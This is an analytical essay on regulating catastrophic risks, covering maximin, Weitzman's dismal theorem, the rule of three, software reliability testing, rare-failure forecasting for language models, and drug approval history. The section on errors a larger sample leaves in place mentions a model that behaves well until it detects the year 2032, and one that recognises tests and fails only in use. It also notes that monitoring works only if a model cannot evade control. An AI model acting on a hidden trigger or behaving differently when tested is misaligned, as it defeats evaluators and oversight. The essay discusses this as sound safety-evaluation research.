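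In practice, Rawls's second condition rarely holds where people disagree about policy. Eliminating the worst case from AI would also eliminate large gains in health and income. There is also more than one possible catastrophe. Sunstein imagines a society that faces dozens of catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with less severe but still very bad ones that are up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely harms.

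In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) writes that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but he lists four conditions that would make this rule attractive. In two of them, the expected loss is large enough that a cost-benefit analysis would also justify precaution. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, and even under those conditions he hesitates if precaution is very costly.

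### Ruin over many decisions

A regulator who judges each product separately on expected value can still take on a very large total risk. Suppose a thousand products come up for approval over the years, and each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing ruin. By the formula for repeated exposure, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of at least one ruin is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

Taleb and colleagues use this argument against people who defend a risk as a one-off, since whatever makes one such risk reasonable also makes the next one reasonable.

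This is a strong argument about policies, but the answer depends on *n*, which counts only products that could cause ruin. If there are ten of them instead of a thousand, the total chance of ruin is about 1%. A government could also use the formula to set a limit, allowing each exposure a chance of about 1 in 100,000 to keep the total below 1% over a thousand exposures. The bacterium would meet that standard only if its risk were at the very bottom of the experts' range.

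An expected-value calculation already partly accounts for repetition. If each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, society would expect roughly a thousand successful releases for every disaster. At $100 billion each, those successes are worth $100 trillion, which equals the loss. For real ruin, however, $100 trillion would understate the loss, because it leaves out everything that people would have gained afterwards.

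### Whether ruin has infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up destruction over time. Because ruin lasts forever, they count its harm as infinite, and multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity. They conclude that no benefit can justify the risk, since benefits are always finite.

One weakness is that humanity doesn't have an infinite future to lose. If it faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year from wars, asteroids and everything else, it would last another 10,000 years on average, so extinction now would be an enormous but finite loss.

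Treating ruin as infinitely harmful also makes it impossible to compare risks, because a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin would be as bad as an even chance. Refusing a technology would rarely avoid this problem, since almost any decision has some remote chance of contributing to ruin, for instance by ruling out a technology that would later have stopped a pandemic. Approval and refusal would then both have infinite expected harm, and the regulator would have no basis for choosing. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some natural risks as practically impossible, but that still relies on probabilities.

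Phillips-Robins adds that people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. Taleb and colleagues would object to this comparison, since they call it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate risks to one's own life with risks to civilisation. They have a point, because others carry on after one person dies, but the other problems remain.

Assigning a very large but finite cost keeps most of what is reasonable in their position. The legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. If the bacterium could cause a loss that large, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 6,000. A regulator who used a higher figure would be stricter but could still compare risks.

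Taleb and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that distrust of scientific models is a reason for more caution. If a model's errors follow a normal curve and ruin lies four standard deviations from the expected outcome, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 30,000. A sceptic who thinks the true spread is twice as wide would put ruin only two standard deviations away, which makes the chance about 1 in 44. This assumes that the sceptic accepts the model's central forecast and doubts only its precision. Someone who thinks the forecast is too gloomy could reasonably conclude that less caution is warranted.

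### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) derives an infinite expected loss without assuming that any single disaster causes an infinite loss.

An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. In a series of disasters where each is ten times worse than the one before, this sum depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. If each disaster is a twentieth as likely as the one before, it adds half as much to the sum, and the total is finite. If each is a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit, even though every individual loss is finite and the worst disasters are extremely improbable.

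Weitzman applied this reasoning to how much people would value money in a disaster. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less. In one common version, its value quadruples whenever consumption halves. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then finite if each further halving is less than a quarter as likely as the one before, and infinite if it is more than a quarter as likely. Weitzman defines a fat tail as one whose probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. In such a tail, each further halving is eventually almost as likely as the one before, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this *dismal theorem* implies that society should give up nearly all its income to guard against the catastrophe.

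He expected the tail to be fat because people have only limited experience, with few or no extreme events, from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. When they allow for errors in that estimate, they assign a higher probability to extreme outcomes.

Weitzman estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", and they now look too high. According to Phillips-Robins, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a 90% probability that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. That leaves a 5% chance of more than 5°C, and how much more depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. There is little chance of exceeding about 6°C if the distribution is normal, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of exceeding 10°C could be over 1%.

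In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that these conditions concern both the structure of the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk.

The arithmetic supports him. In the example above, the expected value is infinite only if consumption can keep halving forever. If consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level, an extra dollar can never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth now, and the expected value is finite. But if the floor is 0.1%, the maximum is a million times, so the result may depend heavily on a floor that nobody can observe.

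Weitzman knew that his model needed a limit, so he put a finite value on avoiding the extinction of civilisation, much as government agencies put a value on a statistical life. He acknowledged that the results would then depend critically on that value. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

The dismal theorem gives regulators a good reason to distrust an analysis that leaves out the most extreme outcomes, unless the analyst can show that including them would make little difference. It doesn't prove that society should spend without limit to avoid a catastrophe.

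### Precaution creates risks too

The objection that precaution forbids inaction as well as action matters most when either could lead to catastrophe. Research on new pathogens might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it, and missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or might provoke one. Phillips-Robins argues that the precautionary principle can't show which choice is safer in such cases. Maximin also gives no reason to prefer one policy to another, because no policy can completely rule out a pandemic and so all have the same worst case.

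Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that even crossing the road carries a risk by pointing out that people don't cross blindfolded and that a pedestrian's mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. They would leave people free to experiment wherever failures stay local. They also prefer precautions that remove a source of danger to those that add something new, because an addition can create new systemic risks. They are therefore wary of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, when people could use ordinary vitamin supplements instead.

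This is a good reply to the claim that precaution would stop all progress, but it doesn't help when refusing a technology could also lead to ruin. If releasing a technology carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin and doing without it carries a 1 in 500 chance, the cautious choice is to release it. Someone who wants above all to avoid ruin should compare the total chance of ruin under each option, which requires at least rough probabilities.

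### Tiny probabilities and miracles

Maximising expected value leads to a different kind of extremism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Phillips-Robins calls this *fanaticism*. An official might have to choose between an air-pollution programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives and research with a tiny chance of preventing extinction. However small that chance is, the research has the higher expected value if the official values humanity's survival highly enough.

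This conclusion is surprisingly hard to reject outright. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than the certainty of saving one. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. After a million such steps, each multiplying the probability by 0.99999, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to say which step was a mistake.

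Phillips-Robins answers that more extravagant claims deserve less belief. If an official judges a claim 20 times less likely whenever the claimed number of lives saved grows tenfold, the expected benefit halves each time. This works well against claims with little evidence, but it is less useful when there is a specific mechanism, as there is for the bacterium. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is large enough that a regulator should not ignore it.

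The potential gains can be enormous too. Sunstein calls these "miracles" and thinks they may be a mirror image of worst cases. If two options have similar downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, he would choose that one even without knowing the odds. Suppose the bacterium also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending hunger for good, a gain worth $100 trillion. On expected value, that chance would cancel out a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally costly disaster.

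Taleb and colleagues would not accept the trade, because a larger possible gain does not improve the chance of survival. The benefits of a postponed technology are often still available later, but people who are hungry now may not live to see them, and some technologies would themselves reduce the risk of ruin.

### The case for putting numbers on it

Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should do a quantified cost-benefit analysis of extreme risks and support it with qualitative reasons. He doesn't think Knightian uncertainty, which he calls deep uncertainty, makes sense in practical policymaking. Officials have to choose something, even if only to do nothing, and their choice implies a bet about the odds. Some theorists add that people who don't keep their probabilities consistent can end up with a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, someone who pays 60 cents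 for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, has spent $1.20 to win a dollar.

Sunstein replies that a probability inferred from a choice isn't necessarily a good one. An observer could infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. He is right, though an implied probability can still help check a decision. If the bacterium regulator refuses on expected value, the refusal implies a belief that the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,000, and other people can ask whether there is any reason to believe that.

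Numerical estimates also help in deciding how much to do. A precautionary principle may require some protection against pandemics, but it doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between vaccines, laboratory inspections and better ventilation. Still, Phillips-Robins warns against taking the figures too literally. When an analysis relies on a low probability of an enormous loss, he wants the agency to give a plausible case for the policy that doesn't rest only on multiplying the two.

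AI shows why this is necessary. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. With Posner's minimum cost of extinction, the expected loss is $2.3 trillion, which the economic benefits of AI might well exceed. But if each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the expected loss is about $300 trillion, or more than two years of world output. Both calculations use the same probability, so any difference in the verdict comes from the price assigned to extinction.

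One compromise would be to set a ceiling on the total chance of ruin and use cost-benefit analysis for everything below it. Sunstein describes experiments in which people chose principles for distributing goods. Most preferred the highest average that still left everyone with a decent minimum, rather than simply maximising the average or helping the worst-off as much as possible. A ceiling on ruin would play a similar role to that minimum. It would require rough probabilities and a decision about how much risk to tolerate, but nobody would have to put a price on human extinction.

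### When to wait

In the bacterium example, a five-year study was the best choice over much of the range of disaster probabilities, but this depended on the study being good at finding the danger. If it caught only one dangerous bacterium in ten, it would be better than immediate approval only when the chance of disaster was above 1 in 500, and at that level refusal would be better than either. The study would then never be the best choice, so it wouldn't justify a five-year delay.

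Waiting also helps less if someone else might act in the meantime. Suppose a rival company abroad has an even chance of releasing the same bacterium during the study. The study would then prevent only about half as many disasters, so the chance of disaster would have to be twice as high to justify it, 1 in 2,250 instead of 1 in 4,500.

The case for precaution also depends on what happens while officials wait. Waiting to approve an unreleased product leaves things as they are, but the harm from a pollutant or an epidemic continues to build up while officials collect data. Sunstein cites the coronavirus pandemic as a case in which delaying regulation could cause many deaths. US guidance issued in 2003 allowed agencies to defer a decision when they lacked data, but stated that delay also has costs. Sunstein observes that agencies will often be unable to calculate those costs because they are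 still waiting for the information they need to do so.

Waiting works unusually well as a policy for mirror bacteria, because delay does little harm and researchers can study much of the danger without making the organism. It works less well for frontier AI, because developers may have to build a more capable model before anyone can test it, and their competitors may not wait.

Releasing a product and monitoring it, rather than studying it first, works only if people can detect the harm and stop it before the loss becomes irreversible. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can offer it to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if the harm appears gradually and the model can't evade control. Monitoring could also reveal a problem with published weights or the bacterium, but by then it would be too late to recall them.

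If releasing a product is irreversible but delaying it isn't, the regulator should hold it back for as long as further study is worthwhile, and refuse it if no study could help. If delay also allows irreversible harm, the regulator can't treat waiting as the safe default. Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If this leads to too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." That is much easier to accept for the bacterium, where excessive caution would cost $100 billion, than for a technology that might have prevented another catastrophe.

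## How much a clean test record proves

A regulator who orders a study will usually learn that nothing went wrong. That is the expected result both for a safe product and for one that fails very rarely, and telling them apart takes many trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

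(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After *n* independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 99% upper bound is about 4.6/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95%) | Clean trials needed (99%) | Trials needed if one fails (95%) | Time for the first column at one trial a second |
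|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 95 years |

The bound is the failure rate at which a product would pass the test only one time in 20. If 20 companies submitted products that bad, about one of them would pass. The bound does not mean that the product has a 95% chance of being safe.

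Under the ceiling discussed earlier, a government might allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin per exposure. Proving by trial alone that a technology meets this limit would take 300,000 clean trials, and if the true chance were right at the limit, running that many trials would have a 95% chance of causing ruin. Testers therefore have to work where a failure does no lasting damage, such as in a simulator or a sealed chamber, and their results are only as reliable as that setting is realistic.

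### A million years of testing

Engineers who design flight controls aim for failure rates at or below the lowest in the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for a failure. With ten copies the wait would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years, but Butler and Finelli observed that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. A single failure would also be very weak evidence of the true failure rate. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last three times as long as these average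 waits.

When a program fails a test, programmers repair the bug and test again, and *reliability growth models* extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵. At the same pace of improvement, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs. But programmers can't repair a bug until it has caused a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause one. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

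Repairs become less productive because the worst bugs show up first. In a military-style command and control program discussed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Reliability growth models usually assume that every repair works, but a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it was meant to fix.

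Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to act, which excludes flight controls. The amount of testing required depends on the number of inputs, so these systems need fewer tests, and testers can finish them quickly if each takes a fraction of a second. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody also has to check whether the answer was right.

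A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when sensors report trouble. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a power company that offered to test such a system on 5,000 simulated emergencies to show that it would fail in at most 1 in 1,000. This modest target made sense because the reactor had other protections. Showing that the system met it with 99% confidence required 4,603 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure.

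Littlewood and Wright argue against repairing a system that fails its test and then starting the same test again, because anyone who keeps doing this will eventually get a pass, however bad the system is. They calculate a new target that takes the failure into account. If the system failed in the first emergency, the repaired version should handle another 6,634 without error. If it failed in the 1,000th, it should handle another 5,635, and if it failed only at the end of the original test, 2,033 more are enough. These targets hold only if the repair did not make the system worse.

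### What a clean record lets one expect

People usually want to know how long a system will go on working, which the rule of three doesn't tell them. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the observer has no initial opinion and the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

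*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Its chance of running for another ten times that long is 1 in 11. An observer needs to see 19 years without a failure to be 95% confident of one more, and the system needs a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

Most observers know something about a system before testing begins, and Littlewood and Strigini let them start from a more favourable belief. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. Suppose an engineer already thinks a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 clean hours raise that figure to 1,001,000. A developer's good record helps only a little more. If a company's last ten systems all met the standard, an observer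 with no other information should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

One could object to how these formulas represent ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini reply that representing it differently would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude, which seems right to me as arithmetic.

A clean record also does little to settle an argument between experts. Someone who thinks a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year already expects a 99.9% chance that the first year will pass without one, so a year without a disaster gives them almost no reason to change their mind.

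Self-driving cars show how much testing is needed even for a familiar danger. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. This is the best case because it assumes no deaths. If the cars killed people at about the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates.

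A fleet of 100,000 cars would cut the 400 years to about five months, but putting that many cars on the road is effectively a commercial release. A regulator can reasonably allow this for cars, because each crash is local and the company can change the software afterwards. Nobody can collect evidence this way about a failure that must not happen even once.

### Getting more out of each test

A safety evaluation of a language model typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. By the rule of three, a clean run of 1,000 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures per billion prompts. Researchers can't run enough random tests to rule out failures at that scale, so they have looked for ways to learn more from each trial.

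Testers can find rare failures faster by searching for them than by testing at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested AI agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body upright. The typical balancing agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 attempts, more than the agent's training had taken, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The researchers used records of earlier, clumsier versions of each agent to train a second program to predict which starting positions would cause trouble, then tested the ones it rated riskiest. In the median case, this found a failure in 198 times fewer attempts than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for balancing.

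Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are. To estimate that, testers can use *importance sampling*, in which they test dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use and then correct for the excess. If they make a situation 100 times as common as it really is, each failure in it counts as a hundredth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues used this method to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, in 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for driving and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for balancing. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also found that importance sampling did better than random sampling in small language models.

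Both methods depend on knowing roughly where failures are likely. Uesato and colleagues assumed that the failures of weak agents are related to those of the final agent. If the final agent has a new weakness, the search may miss it, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. Importance sampling also deliberately produces many failures, which is fine in a simulator but may be dangerous outside one when the failures are severe.

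#### Forecasting from near misses

Another approach makes use of near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might agree to it one time in 10,000, and a tester can estimate that probability even if no harmful answer appears in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, convert each prompt's probability *p* of producing a harmful answer into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, they expect the share of prompts that score above *ψ* to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

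ln(share above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. In an invented example, one prompt in 10 has at least a 0.06% chance of producing a harmful answer, one in 100 has at least a 1.1% chance, and one in 1,000 has at least a 6.6% chance. The corresponding scores are about −2, −1.5 and −1. Each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.5, so one prompt in 100,000 should score at least 0, which corresponds to a 37% chance. A tester who asked each of 1,000 prompts once could easily see no harmful answer, even though the line predicts that some rarer prompts would produce one more than a third of the time.

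Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of a factor of ten could mean forecasting 5% when the true probability is 50%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

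The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the sample and the test prompts come from the same population as the later ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

To fix this, they changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large one, used the small sample to forecast the worst case in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and the most effective attacks were so rare that the small sample usually contained none. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60,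 which means the typical error shrank by a factor of roughly eight. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14 and the typical error by a factor of roughly four.

Without a safeguard, training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking changes that would raise a risk score, and with that safeguard their main method also made leaks much rarer. But the training requires a large sample that includes the rare kinds of attack, and they tested the method only on new cases of the kinds used in training. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the method works on frontier models.

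### Errors that a larger sample leaves in place

All these calculations assume that the test resembles later use. For software, even a close resemblance may not be enough, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one, whereas a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), therefore consider it usually impossible to infer from clean operation in one setting that a system will work acceptably in a similar one. In a related result about forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of uses is large enough.

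A shift in use can also turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose a model always fails on a certain type of request, but only one test prompt in 100 million is of that type. A million test prompts will probably include none. If the request then becomes popular and accounts for one prompt in 10,000, failures become 10,000 times as common although the model hasn't changed. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the more worrying example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests before then would reveal the failure. A model that recognises tests could likewise behave well in them and fail in use at any date.

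A model's average failure rate is almost irrelevant when someone is attacking it, because attackers don't choose prompts at random and can reuse and share any prompt that works. The risk then depends on whether such a prompt exists and how hard it is to find. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, so their forecasts don't cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

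Testers can also count only the failures they check for. Massengill's laboratory could have checked the flavour of a million bottles of elixir without discovering that it was poisonous. Tests can also miss harm that appears after they end. The soil bacterium did its damage only after some years, so a company that tried it on a million plots for one season could not have seen the harm, despite the very large sample.

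## Drug approval as a model for high-risk technology

Drug companies never test a new medicine on enough people to rule out rare harms, and regulators approve it anyway. This approval system has worked well enough that politicians, AI executives and researchers have proposed a similar one for frontier AI. Whether that would work depends on how much of the drug system's success comes from its procedures and how much from the nature of drugs.

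### From animal tests to the pharmacy

In the United States, a company first gives a promising compound to animals to find out which doses are toxic. It must then get the FDA's permission before testing the compound on people in three phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase II, the company gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to find a suitable dose and see whether the drug seems to work. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

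According to *Certified Safe*, the company sends the FDA its results and data on how it makes the drug, and reviewers have six to ten months to decide. The FDA traditionally wants at least two adequate, well-controlled trials, but *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the agency now relies more on evidence gathered after approval. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can require further studies, collect reports of side effects, add warnings to the label or take the drug off the market.

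The agency got many of these powers because of thalidomide. The 1938 law that followed the elixir disaster required evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object before a company could start selling a drug. Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe defects in about 10,000 babies. In the United States, an FDA medical officer named Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time, until news of the defects arrived from Europe. Meanwhile, the American licensee had given tablets to over a thousand doctors as experimental samples, which the law hardly regulated. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States.

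In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove in clinical trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA 180 days to decide and more control over experiments on people. A requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had managed to block it under the old law. But that law allowed a company to start selling a drug if the FDA failed to object in time, so a less stubborn reviewer could have let thalidomide through. After 1962, companies needed the FDA's explicit approval.

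### What 1,500 patients can show

An international guideline, published by the FDA as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), covers drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. It says about 1,500 people should take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency still lists the guideline as current in *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

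By the rule of three, if none of 1,500 patients has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1 in 500. With 100 patients, the limit is 3%. The guideline gives the same 3% limit for the one-year rate of serious harms. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

| True rate of the side effect | Chance of no case among 1,500 patients | Chance of no case among the 100 treated for a year | Expected cases among a million users |
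|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 10 |

The third column matters for harms that take most of a year to appear. If such a harm affects 1% of users, a trial that follows the guideline has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it completely.

Seeing a few cases may not be enough either, because patients also fall ill for other reasons. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack within a year and a drug raises that to 1.5%. A trial with 1,500 patients in each group would see about 22 heart attacks with the drug and 15 without, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year. The painkiller Vioxx caused harm of this kind. Merck sold it from 1999 until 2004, when a long trial showed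 that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The guideline's numbers rest partly on judgement and practicality. It recommends more patients when animal studies or similar drugs suggest a late-developing harm, or when the benefit is small, and allows fewer when the disease is rare. Regulators also accept less evidence when they expedite a review. Of the 20 therapeutic drugs the FDA approved in 2008, eight went through expedited review. Companies had typically tested those eight for effectiveness on 104 patients, compared with 508 for the others, according to Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013).

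### What turns up after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, new safety problems led to action on 71 of them, or 32%. The FDA issued 61 new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a label, and 59 safety communications, but only three drugs left the market for safety reasons. The first action typically came 4.2 years after approval. These actions were about twice as frequent for drugs approved on preliminary evidence or close to the FDA's deadline. This suggests that the FDA misses more problems when it approves drugs in haste, although those drugs may have differed in other ways.

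*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), a more recent count, found that the FDA had taken safety-related action on 130 of 560 drugs (23%), although some had been on sale for only five years. A 2007 law had given the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. Among drugs with a problem in their first five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. But across all drugs, there was no statistically significant change in how soon the FDA acted.

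Companies don't always do the follow-up studies that would find such problems. The FDA asked for 85 such studies of drugs it approved in 2008. By 2013 companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another eight for review, according to a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell (2024) in *An FDA for AI?* Some of the rest may have needed more than five years. The record seems to have improved since. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, reports that companies had completed 76 of the 88 trials they owed on drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, though that count covers only clinical trials, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It would still be unwise to approve a dangerous product on a promise to study it later, because a company already selling its product has less reason to hurry.

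### Why this is safe enough for society

The drug approval system misses problems in about a third of the drugs it approves, but no drug has ever threatened the survival of a society. A side effect harms the person who takes the drug or, as with thalidomide, that person's child. The number of users therefore limits the total harm, and even Vioxx, one of the worst cases on record, was nowhere near an unrecoverable loss.

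Gradual exposure keeps most disasters much smaller than that, because the more common a harm is, the fewer people need to take the drug before someone notices. A side effect that strikes one person in ten will probably appear among the first 30 volunteers, and one that strikes one in a hundred will probably appear among the first 300 patients. In each case, only about three people will probably have suffered it by then. Gradual exposure limits the damage only if the harm appears soon after each dose and doctors recognise it, and neither was true of Vioxx.

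Finally, a company can stop selling a drug, and the tablets already in people's homes don't multiply. Companies rarely have to do this, since a warning often lets doctors keep the drug away from the patients it would hurt.

Medicine also has products that harm people who never took them, and approval trials handle those harms less well. Heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria that can infect anyone, but a trial of whether the drug cures pneumonia doesn't measure that resistance. The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine occasionally mutates, spreads and paralyses unvaccinated people. Health authorities manage such harms mainly through surveillance and rules about use, because enrolling more patients in the original trial would not prevent them.

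### A test that put six men in intensive care

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero was developing against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Two received a placebo. The other six received a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals, and all six went into intensive care with several organs failing (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). They survived, some with permanent injuries.

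The antibody activated immune cells and triggered a massive release of inflammatory signals. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose doses for people, explains that the receptor it acted on is distributed differently on monkey and human immune cells. Testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger. The same review describes fialuridine, an antiviral drug that had looked harmless in several species. In a 1993 trial, it destroyed patients' livers, killing five and leaving two others needing transplants, because it entered human cells by a route the animals lacked.

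Because of the London trial's design, six men had bad reactions instead of one. Senn, in *Ethical and Practical Issues in Phase 1 Trials in Healthy Volunteers*, points out that the men received the drug at intervals. But the intervals were only about ten minutes, and the symptoms took around an hour to develop, so the doctors had dosed everyone before they understood that anything was wrong. Mayor (2007), in *UK report recommends better planning for phase I drug trials*, reported that a Royal Statistical Society working party found the design "not well suited" to testing safety.

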